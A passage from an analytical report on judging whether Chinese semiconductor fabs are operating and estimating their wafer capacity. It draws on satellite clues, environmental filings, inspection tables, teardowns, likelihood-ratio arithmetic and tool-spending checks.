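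Brewer and colleagues also cite a 2021 competition to track buildings through two years of monthly images with 4-metre pixels. The winning methods reached an F1 score of 0.45, where 1 would mean finding every building with no false detections. Large fabs should be easier to track than the ordinary buildings in that competition, but the result is a reason not to rely on 3-metre images alone.

Newer systems break a site into parts, much as a human analyst does. Mondal and colleagues give a general AI model descriptions of the components expected at each type of facility, and have it zoom in on each component at a suitable scale. The system then averages the component scores and picks the best-matching type. In tests on six types of industrial site in the United States, India and China, it beat earlier methods that need no training by more than 10 percentage points in F1 score. The system classifies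 images of sites that somebody has already found, so the result does not show how well it would search a province.

The approach could suit fabs, since an analyst can change the list of parts without retraining the model, but its scores need careful interpretation. When Mondal and colleagues asked one model to state its confidence, it gave at least 0.9 for 98.7 per cent of 35,200 answers, and its average confidence was almost the same whether it judged a part present or absent. They got better results from the probabilities the model assigned internally to "yes" and "no". An analyst who asks a chatbot whether an image shows a nitrogen plant would do better to check the tanks by eye than to rely on the percentage it gives.

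## Telling an empty shell from an operating fab

A building with cooling towers, gas tanks and exhaust ducts may still contain no chip-making machines. Contractors install most of these systems before the first wafer arrives, and several Chinese projects have run out of money at about that point. An analyst needs evidence of what happens inside to decide whether a candidate is an operating fab, and nearly all of that evidence is indirect.

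### A ladder of status

Five stages cover a fab's progress from a closed roof to steady output. The analyst assigns each building the highest stage the evidence supports and records the date of that evidence. Companies and local governments announce progress but rarely announce that a project has stopped, so the analyst has to look for evidence against each stage.

| Stage | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
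|---|---|---|
| Structure closed | Complete roof and walls, no tower cranes | Open bays or bare trusses in a recent image |
| Cleanroom fitted | Cooling towers and exhaust ducts in place, a notice that the cleanroom contractor has finished | No cooling equipment, or a cleanroom tender still open |
| Tools installed | Suppliers' delivery announcements, advertisements for installation engineers, crates at the loading dock | Machines pledged to a bank as unused, suppliers suing for payment |
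| Pilot wafers | Process waste such as spent photoresist, sample chips in customers' hands | No discharge permit for the site, inspectors who find nobody there |
| Volume production | Output stated in an acceptance report, repeat orders for consumables, the fab's chips in products on sale | Tiny output in the yearly permit report, customers still testing samples |

Satellite images can show whether the building is enclosed and often whether the cooling plant is there. Identifying the later stages depends mostly on documents. The move from installed tools to pilot wafers is the hardest to see, because nothing outside the building has to change. The status of SwaySure's line in Shenzhen, for example, is disputed.

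The stages overlap. When 润西微电子 (Runxi) reported making 25,000 wafers a month at its Chongqing power-chip line, it had bought all of its tools but installed only 90 per cent of them. A fab can also return to an earlier stage if its owner runs out of money or spare parts, so one that was in volume production in 2023 may not be in 2026.

### Why a warm building proves little

A cleanroom has to stay clean whether or not anyone is making chips in it. Fans push air through the ceiling filters day and night, because dust would settle and damp air would leak in if they stopped. The exhaust system constantly draws air out, and chillers have to cool and dry the outside air that replaces it.

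Tools add to this load even when they are idle. Operators usually leave vacuum pumps and furnaces running between jobs, since restarting them can release particles and upset a tuned process. They also keep ultrapure water moving so that bacteria do not grow in the pipes.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fab draws 40 MW at full output, and 30 MW of that does not depend on the number of wafers. It would draw 32.5 MW at a quarter of full output and 30 MW with no wafers. An error by a factor of 1.4, as in Epoch AI's power estimates for data centres, would hide the difference between a full fab and an idle one.

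Contractors also run the air system for weeks to clean and certify the room before the first tool is installed, so a warm building probably has a fitted cleanroom but may not be making wafers. A lack of heat is more conclusive, because a site that gives off none on several winter days almost certainly has no working cleanroom.

### Signs visible from above

#### Cooling-tower vapour

A cooling tower blows out warm air saturated with water. Whether a white plume forms depends on the outside air it mixes with. If the tower's air leaves at 30 °C on a winter day of 5 °C and 80 per cent humidity, an equal mixture of the two is at 17.5 °C and contains about 23 per cent more water vapour than air at that temperature can hold. The excess condenses into visible droplets. On a summer day of 30 °C and 60 per cent humidity, an equal mixture with tower air at 35 °C reaches only about 83 per cent of saturation,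 so no plume appears.

The same tower under the same load can therefore show a plume in January and none in July, so a lack of vapour over Shenzhen in summer is not evidence that a fab is idle. The best comparison is with another plant in the same image whose cooling towers are known to be running. If that plant has a plume and the candidate has none, the candidate is probably idle or lightly loaded, unless its towers are designed to suppress plumes.

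#### Thermal images

Free thermal images from the American Landsat 8 and 9 satellites have pixels 100 metres wide. The files are resampled to 30 metres, which makes the images look sharper than they are. Runxi's production building would fill only about two and a half of the 100-metre pixels, and the central utility building beside it would fill less than one.

Small hot objects are hard to detect in Landsat's 100-metre thermal pixels. If cooling towers covering 400 square metres were 15 °C warmer than their surroundings, they would raise a pixel's average by only 0.6 °C. On a sunny morning, the temperature difference between a dark roof and a pale one can be larger than that. Night images avoid most of this problem, but Landsat takes few of them.

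Finer thermal images exist but have been hard to get. SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite with thermal pixels of about 3.5 metres in 2023, but it failed after roughly six months. Images of that quality could show which end of a roof is warm or which of two matching buildings has its chillers running, but not whether a cleanroom is working or idle.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that an analyst can hardly extract the number of chips in a data centre, their type or their power use from satellite images. The federation agreed that images cannot show hardware indoors, but defended them as an independent check on visible equipment and construction. For a fab, too, satellite images offer little more than this check.

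#### Exhaust stacks

New roof stacks would be a good sign of tool installation, but they can be too narrow to see in satellite images. Runxi gave each chamber of its epitaxy tools a separate stack, and had 25 stacks in place by 2023. Each was designed for about 1,000 cubic metres of gas an hour. At a typical speed of 10 metres a second, that needs a pipe only about 19 centimetres wide, less than one pixel in a 30-centimetre image.

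Runxi's acid-exhaust scrubbers each handle up to 96,000 cubic metres an hour and would need ducts nearly two metres wide. Ducts that size would be easy to see, but they were already on the roof to serve the older 200 mm line, so they don't show whether a newer line is running. Large ducts are more useful evidence on a new building, though they show only that the exhaust system is ready.

#### Tankers

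Gas and chemical deliveries begin before production, because crews purge the pipes with nitrogen and test every tool. A fab with its own nitrogen plant may need few nitrogen tankers even at full output. Lorries removing spent acid and solvent are a better sign of wafer processing, but from above they look much like those delivering fresh chemicals.

A satellite image also shows only one moment. If six tankers visited a fab at scattered times each day and each stayed an hour, a single image would have a 25 per cent chance of showing one, and five images in a row would all miss them about 24 per cent of the time. The analyst needs a long series of images before an absence of tankers is much evidence that the fab is not operating.

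#### Car parks

A full car park shows that people are working on the site, but they may be building the fab or installing its tools rather than running it. An empty one is weaker evidence in China than it might be in Arizona, because many fab workers live in dormitories or arrive by company bus or electric bicycle. Most images are also taken in mid-morning, so they don't show the night shift.

Construction crews go home for the Lunar New Year holiday, while a fab in volume production seldom stops. Cars, vapour and deliveries during that week are therefore much better evidence of production than the same signs in May.

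#### Night lights

Satellite measurements of night-time light are the weakest of these clues. The main public sensor, carried by American weather satellites, has pixels about 750 metres wide, or some 56 hectares each. Even TSMC's Fab 18 site would fit inside one pixel, which would also include light from neighbouring streets. A fab's main building has almost no windows and contributes very little of the site's light, and a floodlit construction site can be brighter than a finished plant.

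### Signs in documents

#### Waste

Processing wafers produces waste that an empty cleanroom does not. Runxi's acceptance report lists spent photoresist and solvents, sulphuric and phosphoric acid, and liquid containing arsenic, and it names three Chongqing companies that collect its hazardous waste. An analyst can look for the fab in those companies' environmental papers. Since 2022, China has also required its main polluters to publish a yearly environmental statement that includes hazardous waste. A large rise in reported waste from one year to the next suggests a move from pilot to volume production.

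The choice of pollutant matters if two lines share a site. Runxi's nitrogen oxide figures cover both the new 300 mm line and the older one, because the two share exhaust stacks. Arsenic left through a new stack that Runxi built for the 300 mm line, and the monitoring data implied emissions of about 38 grams a year. That tiny amount doesn't indicate how much the line produced, but it is fairly good evidence that tools on the new line had been running with arsenic, which chipmakers use to alter silicon's electrical properties.

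#### Discharge permits

A company normally obtains its discharge permit before production starts, so the permit alone is evidence of a fitted cleanroom or installed tools at most. The reports that permit holders must then file are more useful because they can give actual output, operating hours and emissions. Inspectors in Shenzhen check that firms have filed these reports, according to entries on permit holders published by the Longhua district branch of the city's environment bureau (深圳市生态环境局龙华管理局, 2024).

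The absence of a permit is stronger evidence against production, unless a tenant sends its waste through its landlord's treatment plant. The analyst should therefore also search for permits under the landlord's name and the street address.

#### Hiring

Advertisements for shift operators are stronger evidence of an operating fab if the company repeats them for months. Annual filings to the company register also show how many employees a company enrols in social insurance, although some companies keep the number private. Twelve insured staff are too few to run a large fab, but an affiliate or a labour agency may employ the other workers. A company with 400 may be running one, or may have hired early for a fab that never opens.

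#### Teardowns

In a teardown, a laboratory opens a product and examines its chips under a microscope. The Canadian firm TechInsights did this with Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone in September 2023 and identified a processor made by SMIC on a 7 nm process. Such a finding is close to proof that a company has processed wafers at that node, and finding the chip in a phone on general sale is evidence of volume production.

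A teardown rarely shows which building a chip came from, because a company with several fabs can run the same process in more than one. The date code on a package usually gives the packaging date, which may be long after the wafer left the fab. In 2024 TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, so not every Ascend on sale is evidence of a working fab in China.

#### Acceptance reports for two Beijing lines

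Changxin Jidian's *集成电路标准厂房（二期）项目（一阶段）竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (2024) better documents the occupant of the Beijing memory project with the generic title. It is the completion acceptance report for the project's first stage. Construction began on 5 December 2022 and commissioning on 2 January 2024, and inspectors took measurements from 4 to 22 November 2024. The company left the fields for location, product, planned capacity and actual capacity blank.

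The report is good evidence that Changxin Jidian occupies at least part of the site and had a line running there by November 2024, since an acceptance check is meant to be done under normal operating conditions. It is not enough to estimate output. "First stage" could mean one of the two planned production buildings or only part of one, so the report is also not enough to count two operating fabs.

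A filled-in capacity field can also mislead. 中国电子工程设计院 (2026), the design institute that wrote Runxi's report, also wrote one for a line making power chips on 150 mm wafers in Beijing's Shunyi district. The line started commissioning in December 2025, and inspectors checked it in January 2026. The report gives its "actual production capacity" as 720,000 wafers a year, exactly the design figure. A new line is very unlikely to reach full output within a month or so, so the field almost certainly records what the installed line could make. Runxi's report is clearer because it gives output during the check separately from capacity.

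The Shunyi line occupies converted buildings in an existing car plant, so a scan for new shells would miss it, as it would miss Runxi's line.

### What official spot checks add

Government inspectors can enter buildings that outside analysts cannot. Shenzhen's ecology and environment bureau publishes the results of spot checks for which it picks both the firms and the inspectors at random. Each entry gives the company, the address, the time of the visit and a short note of what the inspectors saw. The Longhua branch's tables run from at least the first quarter of 2023 (深圳市生态环境局龙华管理局, 2023) to the second quarter of 2025 (深圳市生态环境局龙华管理局, 2025).

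The wording needs care, because only some phrases describe production:

| Phrase in the table | Meaning | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 正在生产 | Producing | The plant was running at that hour |
| 已搬迁 | Moved away | The company has left the address |
| 现场无人员 | Nobody on site | No activity at that hour |
| 空厂房 | Empty factory building | No production |
| 在线监测正在运行 | Online monitor running | The monitor works; production unknown |
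| 未发现环境违法行为 | No environmental offence found | Nothing about production |

In September 2024, inspectors from 深圳市生态环境局龙华管理局 (2024) wrote that the exhaust monitor at a car plant in Guanlan was running and its readings were normal. They did not write that the plant was making cars, so an analyst should not record it as producing on the basis of their report.

Online readings can also make a working plant look idle. At a maker of phone parts in Foxconn's industrial park, one exhaust monitor read zero for 45 hours in August 2024. Inspectors found the workshop producing normally. Vibration had shaken a plug out of its socket and cut the power to the monitor. A zero reading on a fab's monitor is therefore not enough on its own to conclude that the fab has shut.

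#### The search for Shenzhen's fabs

Guanlan is in Longhua district, so the Longhua tables are the place to look for its chip plants. A search of 146 entries found no chip fab, and PXW, Pengxinxu, SwaySure, Pengjin and SMIC do not appear. The search covered the first 64 entries in the table for the third quarter of 2024, the first 60 in the 2024 checks on permit holders, and all 22 in 深圳市生态环境局's *2023年深圳市龙华区“双随机、一公开”日常检查结果公示表（第三季度第二批）* (2023).

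One company in the 2023 table is a false lead. A keyword search for 晶圆 (wafer) would flag it because it washes wafers, and inspectors recorded it as producing, but it makes camera modules and other components. Its cleaning produces about 338 tonnes of wastewater a year, while Runxi's line discharged the same amount in under two hours.

Shenzhen's list of key water polluters needs the same caution. 深圳市生态环境局's *深圳市2023年水环境重点排污单位名录* (2023) lists 深圳赛意法微电子 under integrated circuit manufacturing, but the firm is an STMicroelectronics joint venture that packages and tests chips.

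The 2023 table also shows how quickly registered addresses go out of date. Of its 22 entries, 11 are for companies that had moved away, and only five record a plant as producing. The companies listed are mostly small workshops, which move far more easily than a fab, but a registered address is still weak evidence that a company is there.

Other districts of the city need their own search. 深圳市生态环境局南山管理局's *2024年深圳市南山区“双随机、一公开”日常检查结果公示表（第四季度第1批）* (2024) covers Nanshan district in the same layout. Pingshan is the obvious district to search next, because SMIC has its Shenzhen site there and Pensun built next door. The analyst should remove duplicates when combining tables, because all 19 entries in 深圳市生态环境局龙华管理局's (2024) second batch for the third quarter recur in the full-quarter table.

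### Three fabs that did not produce as planned

#### Wuhan Hongxin

Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing (HSMC) began in 2017 with a plan to spend about 128 billion yuan on a fab for 14 nm and later 7 nm chips. It recruited Chiang Shang-yi, a former head of research at TSMC, as chief executive. Nikkei Asia reported in August 2020 that HSMC had hired more than 50 other people from TSMC.

In December 2019 HSMC held a ceremony to welcome an advanced lithography machine from the Dutch maker ASML. About a month later it pledged the machine to a local bank for a loan of roughly 580 million yuan. The public record of the pledge listed the machine as new and not yet in use. In July 2020 the government of Dongxihu, the Wuhan district where HSMC was building, warned that a shortage of money could halt the project at any time.

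A satellite image from mid-2020 would have shown a huge main building with unfinished work around it. On its own, the image would have suggested a closed structure awaiting fit-out, which was close to the truth. An analyst who also relied on news of the lithography machine and the TSMC recruits could have wrongly concluded that HSMC was installing a production line. A fab needs hundreds of machines, so the arrival of one did not show that a line was being installed, and the record of the machine's pledge was better evidence of the project's state than the ceremony.

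District-owned companies took over HSMC in November 2020, and in early 2021 HSMC told its remaining staff that it had no plan to restart. The site stayed publicly owned, and a large government-owned building is an obvious place for another chip project. An analyst should therefore keep the site on the watch list and treat any new occupant as a separate candidate.

#### GlobalFoundries in Chengdu

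GlobalFoundries and the city of Chengdu announced their venture in February 2017. They planned to start with older processes in 2018 and add a newer 22 nm process in 2019. Contractors put up the main building quickly, but in October 2018 the partners dropped the first phase and revised the rest of the plan. GlobalFoundries closed the venture in 2020.

In late 2018, the site had a finished fab building on a tidy campus, and its owner already ran fabs in three countries, but there was no evidence of tools. An analyst might reasonably have forecast production within a year based on the building and the owner's experience, but a fab on that schedule should have had crates arriving and suppliers announcing deliveries.

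Chinese trade media reported in 2023 that Huali, a contract chipmaker in Shanghai's Hua Hong group, was taking over the plant. A company that takes over a finished building can start production much sooner than one that builds on bare land, so an analyst who had removed the site from the list in 2020 needed to add it back.

#### Tacoma in Nanjing

Tacoma Semiconductor planned a 200 mm fab in Nanjing to make image sensors and other products. Its best credential was an agreement with Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli contract chipmaker, which announced in 2017 that it would provide technology and expertise in return for payments and a share of the capacity. Tacoma put up buildings but failed to raise the money for a production line, and it entered bankruptcy proceedings in 2020.

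Satellite images would have suggested a modest fab at the shell stage, and later images would have shown little change. The bankruptcy administrator became responsible for the land and buildings. A buyer may appear in court notices or land records. If none does, the occupant should stay blank in the candidate record.

#### Signs of a stall

Once the roof is on, a site that looks unchanged may still be active, because fit-out happens indoors. But if cranes stand in the same position in images taken months apart, or the gas yard is still an empty slab a year after the roof closed, the project has probably stalled. The analyst can search court records for contractors suing over unpaid bills. The central bank's credit reference centre has run the national register of pledged equipment since 2021, and a search there under the company's name may show whether its tools are security for a loan.

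### Combining the clues

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case if they are independent. Odds make the arithmetic simple:

final odds = starting odds × likelihood ratio of each clue

A clue's likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing it if the fab is operating, divided by the chance of seeing it if the fab is not. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose the odds that a fab is operating start at even, or 1 to 1. The company has advertised for night-shift operators for months. If 60 per cent of operating fabs and 20 per cent of idle ones would advertise like this, the likelihood ratio is 3. A supplier's prospectus also records repeat orders from the fab for polishing pads, which wear out as wafers pass through. If the chance of finding such a record is 60 per cent for an operating fab and 15 per cent for an idle one, that ratio is 4. The final odds are 1 × 3 × 4, or 12 to 1, a probability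 of about 92 per cent.

If the analyst has no prospectus but finds that the company's insured workforce has grown sharply, that growth alone might also deserve a likelihood ratio of 4. But the advertisements and the larger workforce come from the same hiring drive, so the workforce figure adds little new evidence. If 90 per cent of operating fabs that advertised would show the growth, and 60 per cent of idle ones that advertised would too, the extra ratio is only 1.5. The final odds that the fab is operating are 4.5 to 1, or a probability of 82 per cent. Treating the two clues as independent would have understated the chance of error as 8 per cent instead of 18.

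The starting odds matter just as much. If the analyst starts at 1 to 4 because the company has a record of unpaid bills, the advertisements and the prospectus together raise the odds to 3 to 1, a probability of 75 per cent.

The likelihood ratio also depends on what "not operating" means. Suppose 60 per cent of operating fabs show vapour on a cold morning, as do 50 per cent of idle but fitted-out cleanrooms and 2 per cent of bare shells. Vapour has a ratio of 30 against a bare shell and 1.2 against an idle cleanroom. An analyst who has already seen cooling towers running should use the lower figure.

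The same method applies to the search of the Longhua tables, which did not find the fab. If an operating fab had a 10 per cent chance of appearing in those 146 entries and an idle one 5 per cent, the likelihood ratio for not finding it would be 0.90 divided by 0.95, or about 0.95. That would lower the odds that the fab is operating from 12 to 1 to about 11.4 to 1, and the probability would still round to 92 per cent.

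## Estimating what a fab can make

Two operating fabs of the same size can matter very differently for AI, because one may make power chips for washing machines and the other processors for Huawei's accelerators. The analyst therefore works out what a confirmed fab makes, then estimates how many wafers a month it could process, before adding it to a total.

### Product and node

A survey of AI chips only needs to sort fabs into advanced logic, DRAM and ordinary chips (everything else, from flash memory to sensors). The US definition of advanced logic starts at 16/14 nm, but SMIC makes Huawei's accelerators on 7 nm-class processes, so a fab that stops at 14 nm adds little to a count of accelerators even though it meets that definition.

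DRAM is harder to sort. To turn DRAM chips into HBM, a manufacturer adds through-silicon vias, copper connections that run vertically through each chip, and then stacks the chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) noted in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a later SemiAnalysis report, that packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu were building capacity for both steps. HBM production may therefore leave no trace in the DRAM fab's own paperwork.

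Most DRAM never becomes HBM. Epoch AI (2026) estimates that HBM accounts for about 9 per cent of CXMT's wafer capacity in 2026. But ordinary DRAM can be used in AI chips too. Epoch thinks Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which was in mass production early in 2026, probably uses slower memory similar to the kind in phones. The safest course is to list every modern DRAM fab and estimate its HBM share separately.

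#### Evidence of the node

Environmental reports often state a planned node, but a company can rename a process without changing it. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT's DRAM fell under the first US controls in 2022. The 2023 rules changed how DRAM is measured, which put the same process just outside the controls, and CXMT relabelled it from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm.

The tools a fab buys limit what it can make. A fab needs immersion scanners, lithography machines that focus light through a film of water, to make 7 nm chips, but a fab that has them may still be making 28 nm chips. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues noted that one such machine, ASML's NXT:1980, can produce 7 nm-class logic, and that some SMIC facilities may legally buy it.

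Job advertisements help if they mention a specific technique. A request for experience with FinFETs, the three-dimensional transistors used from about 16 nm down, suggests advanced logic, while a request for experience with through-silicon vias suggests HBM or advanced packaging. In either case, the company may be describing a process it hopes to develop.

A satellite image does not show which process node a fab runs, because a 28 nm line and a 7 nm line differ mainly in the mix of tools inside the building and in how many times each wafer goes through them.

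#### What a teardown measures

A teardown is the best evidence of the node because the laboratory measures the circuits themselves. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) cut through Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor and imaged it with an electron microscope. Neighbouring transistor gates were 57 nm apart, and rows of basic circuit blocks were 228 nm high. On SMIC's previous process, the gates were about 63 nm apart and the rows 252 nm high.

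Multiplying gate spacing by row height gives a rough estimate of the area a circuit block needs. This estimate fell by 18 per cent, so the chip came from a newer process, which SMIC calls N+3. Ahmad and Wagner judged the process about as dense as TSMC's N6, an improved version of TSMC's 7 nm process.

A single dimension can mislead about how advanced a process is. The finest metal wires on N+3 are 32.5 nm apart, closer than the 36 nm on Intel's 18A, yet N+3 is well behind 18A overall.

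In the same teardown, some of the phones contained CXMT DRAM with a density of about 0.3 gigabits per square millimetre, just over the 0.288 that BIS set as its advanced-node limit in December 2024. At least one CXMT fab was therefore probably making advanced DRAM as BIS then defined it, though the chip does not show which one.

### Floor area per wafer

Every tool needs floor space, so a cleanroom's area limits how many wafers it can process:

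capacity in wpm = 1,000 × clean area ÷ area needed per 1,000 wpm

The table shows the area per 1,000 wpm for five lines. The Chongqing figures come from Runxi's environmental report, which also describes the older 200 mm line in the same building. The figures for SK Hynix's M14 memory fab in South Korea, the JASM plant in Japan and the first three phases of TSMC's Fab 18 in Taiwan come from company announcements.

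| Line | Product | Clean area (m²) | Planned capacity (wpm) | m² per 1,000 wpm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix M14 | DRAM | 66,000 | 200,000 | 330 |
| Chongqing, 200 mm | 0.35–0.18 µm chips | 13,271 | 60,000, or 26,700 at 300 mm | 221, or 498 at 300 mm |
| Runxi, Chongqing | 90 nm power chips | 15,230 | 30,000 | 508 |
| JASM, Kumamoto | 28–12 nm logic | 45,000 | 55,000 | 818 |
| TSMC Fab 18 | 5 nm logic | 160,000 | 83,000 | 1,920 |

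The two Chongqing lines need almost the same space per wafer once the 200 mm wafers are converted to 300 mm equivalents by area, although the unconverted figures are very different. For logic, the space per wafer roughly quadruples between Runxi's 90 nm process and TSMC's 5 nm process.

#### Why finer chips take more floor

A wafer on an advanced line goes through the tools far more often than one on a less advanced line. According to Runxi's environmental report, a chip can need from a few to several dozen lithography passes and as many as several hundred process steps. If a wafer needs three times as many steps, the fab needs about three times as many tools to finish the same number of wafers each month.

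Some steps require more tools but no extra exposure. Ahmad and Wagner inferred that SMIC uses a single exposure to make the fins of its N+3 transistors, which stand about 32 nm apart. A scanner prints lines 128 nm apart. Other machines then coat the sides of each line with a thin film and remove the original line, leaving two in its place, and repeat the process to make four. This takes many rounds of deposition, etching and cleaning.

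TSMC avoids some of this work by using extreme ultraviolet machines, which SMIC cannot buy, so SMIC probably needs more floor space than TSMC did for chips of the same density. For a Chinese 7 nm-class line, a reasonable range is 1,200 to 1,900 m² per 1,000 wpm, between the JASM and Fab 18 figures. No Chinese company has confirmed that range.

### From a roof to a wafer count

An analyst can measure a building's roof area from an image but has to estimate how much of the building is cleanroom. SK Hynix described M14 as 333 metres long and 163 metres wide, with two cleanroom floors. Each floor would cover about 61 per cent of the footprint. Assuming 50 to 80 per cent for a single floor allows for other layouts.

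The Chongqing production building has a footprint of 24,731 square metres. An analyst who knew only this would estimate that one cleanroom floor covers roughly 12,400 to 19,800 square metres.

| If the fab makes | m² per 1,000 wpm | Estimated capacity (wpm) |
|---|---|---|
| DRAM | 330 | 37,000–60,000 |
| Older power or logic chips | 500 | 25,000–40,000 |
| 28–12 nm logic | 800 | 15,000–25,000 |
| 7 nm-class logic | 1,200–1,900 | 6,500–16,500 |

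Estimated capacity ranges from 6,500 to 60,000 wafers per month depending on the product, so the analyst has to identify the product first. Even then, the top of each product's range is at least 1.6 times the bottom. The uncertainty for DRAM may be greater than the table suggests, because M14 opened in 2015 and newer DRAM takes more process steps.

The method can be tested on the Chongqing plant because its building plans are public. Its two lines total about 56,700 wafers per month in 300 mm equivalents, well above the 25,000 to 40,000 that the method gives for older chips. The method's area per wafer came from this plant, so the error must lie in the assumed clean area. The report places both lines on the third floor of the production building, but their clean areas total 28,501 square metres, more than the building's footprint.

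Some of that space is probably in the support building next door, where Runxi planned its ion implantation, polishing and epitaxy tools. Adding that building's roof area raises the upper end of the estimate to about 51,000 wpm, which is still a little low. An analyst should measure attached support buildings as well, and treat any estimate from area alone as accurate to within a factor of two at best.

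A tall building may hold two cleanroom floors, as M14 does, which would double the figure. Shadows show its height, but a photograph or plan is better evidence of its layout.

### Design capacity, installed capacity and output

A floor-area estimate is closest to design capacity, the number of wafers the building could process once it is full of tools. The 140,000 wafers per month planned for one Huawei-linked DRAM plant, for example, is a design figure. Installed capacity is what the tools already inside could process, and output is what the fab actually processes.

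Design and installed capacity can differ for years. The older Chongqing line was approved for 60,000 wpm but passed its 2010 acceptance check for only 10,000. Construction finished in April 2008, but the owner did not commission monitoring at full production until September 2020.

SMIC is one of the few Chinese chipmakers that report both their capacity and how much of it they use. In the second quarter of 2026, its monthly capacity was equivalent to 1.1 million 200 mm wafers, and it used 93.7 per cent of that, according to The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026). Those figures imply output of nearly 3.1 million wafers over the quarter. SMIC shipped 2.9 million, perhaps because some wafers were still on the line when the quarter ended.

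SMIC's total of 1.1 million wafers is in 200 mm equivalents. Dividing by 2.25 gives about 490,000 wafers at 300 mm, and most of those carry older chips, so the total is a poor guide to how many 7 nm wafers SMIC can make.

### Adding up the tools

If the count of fabs is roughly complete, the tools those fabs need should match the tools China bought. To check, the analyst multiplies the capacity that fabs added in a year by the cost of equipping it, then compares the result with what China spent on tools that year.

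Project budgets give a rough cost of capacity. Runxi planned to spend 7.55 billion yuan on 30,000 wpm, or about $35 million per 1,000 wpm. The Beijing memory project's budget was 53.5 billion yuan for 70,000 wpm, or about $107 million per 1,000 wpm. TSMC announced more than NT$500 billion for the first three phases of Fab 18, or about $200 million per 1,000 wpm. If tools take three-quarters of the budget, 1,000 wpm of DRAM needs about $80 million of tools and 1,000 wpm of the most advanced logic needs about $150 million.

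Chinese customs publishes imports of chip-making machines under tariff heading 8486, broken down by exporting country and Chinese province. Large toolmakers report their revenue from China. SEMI estimated total equipment sales in China at $49.6 billion in 2024. That total includes testing machines, tools for foreign-owned fabs, and sales by Chinese toolmakers, so the analyst has to count or subtract those too.

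#### The $7.3 billion estimate

Patel and colleagues expected the Huawei network to spend $7.3 billion on foreign tools in 2024, 27 per cent more than in 2023. It had spent almost nothing in 2022. More than half of the equipment came from American companies. With SMIC and CXMT, which Patel and colleagues described as close partners of Huawei, the network would have been the world's second-largest buyer, after TSMC.

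At the costs above, $7.3 billion would equip about 49,000 wpm of advanced logic or 91,000 wpm of DRAM. The logic would need about 93,000 square metres of cleanroom and the DRAM about 30,000. If the fabs counted in the network contain far less space than that, either the estimate is too high or the tools are somewhere else.

The estimate also does not fit well with a later one from the same firm. If spending grew 27 per cent to reach $7.3 billion, it was about $5.7 billion in 2023 and $13 billion over the two years. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues wrote only that Huawei had bought "over $9B" of tools, some of them to copy. The two figures may cover different groups of companies, but the $7.3 billion is best treated as approximate.

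In the same 2025 report, they raised the possibility that buyers had diverted more than $30 billion of imported tools to Huawei's fabs. By the same arithmetic, those tools would fill 120,000 to 380,000 square metres of cleanroom, and the upper figure is more than twice the size of Fab 18. Buildings on that scale would be hard to miss in satellite images, so anyone who accepts the $30 billion figure should be able to point to them, or to warehouses where the tools are stored.

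#### What a gap could mean

A mismatch does not show on its own that a fab is missing from the count.

| Result | Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Sales exceed what the counted fabs need | Missed fabs | Compare imports with counted fabs province by province |
| | Stockpiling | See whether imports fall in later years while capacity keeps growing |
| | Wrong cost or area per wafer | Repeat the sum with the range of values |
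| Sales fall short | Chinese-made tools | Read Chinese toolmakers' filings |
| | Partly empty cleanrooms | Look for installed capacity in acceptance reports |
| | Purchases through third countries | Compare China's import data with other countries' export data |

Chinese companies stockpile tools, so a single year's imports are a poor guide to that year's construction, and a total over three or four years is better. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues reported that CXMT bought several years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected to join the Entity List. They also described Chinese companies rushing to order Japanese machines in the months between a new US rule and Japan's matching one.

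An analyst who looks only at imported tools will underestimate what a fab can make if the fab also uses Chinese tools. Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (2026) reported a claim by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment that its lithography machines had processed more than ten million wafers on domestic production lines. The figure comes from the manufacturer through a state newspaper, and it may count a wafer once for each pass through a machine. These were dry machines, which print the coarser layers, but a fab that buys them for those layers needs fewer imports.

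### Checking the total against finished chips

The other outside check works back from AI chips to wafers. Published estimates of China's advanced capacity differ by more than a factor of two, so a calculation that narrows the range is worth doing.

In September 2025, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues forecast that SMIC would have capacity for 45,000 wafers per month at 7 nm and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called these figures conservative. Five months later, Nikkei put output for all of China at fewer than 20,000 wafers, presumably per month, with a target of 100,000 within one to two years, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). ARY News' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* takes its numbers from the same Nikkei article, so it isn't independent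 evidence.

SemiAnalysis gave capacity and Nikkei gave output, but idle tools probably do not explain the gap between their figures, because SMIC was using over 90 per cent of its total capacity a few months later. The two sources may define advanced chips differently, or one may be wrong.

SMIC may no longer be the only Chinese foundry that can make 7 nm-class chips. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* (2026) reported that a subsidiary of Hua Hong could make them and expected to reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. In August, The Standard still described SMIC as the only Chinese foundry able to mass-produce them. Both reports can be true if Hua Hong was in pilot production.

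#### From wafers to accelerators

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. About 1.07 million of the 2026 units are versions of the Ascend 950, which has two processor dies of roughly 400 square millimetres each. The other 430,000 are the older 910C, which has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each.

Large dies fail more often, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are spread evenly:

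share of good dies = e^(−die area × defects per unit area)

Epoch illustrates this with a 137 mm² phone processor. If 70 per cent of those dies work, only 12 per cent of 800 mm² dies would work at the same defect density. About 35 per cent of the Ascend 950's dies and 18 per cent of the 910C's would work. The table also applies Epoch's assumption that 80 per cent of chips survive packaging.

| | Ascend 950 | Ascend 910C |
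|---|---|---|
| Whole dies on a 300 mm wafer | 143 | 80 |
| Working dies | 50 | 14 |
| Finished chips per wafer | 20 | 6 |
| Units in 2026 | 1,070,000 | 430,000 |
| Wafers needed | 53,000 | 75,000 |

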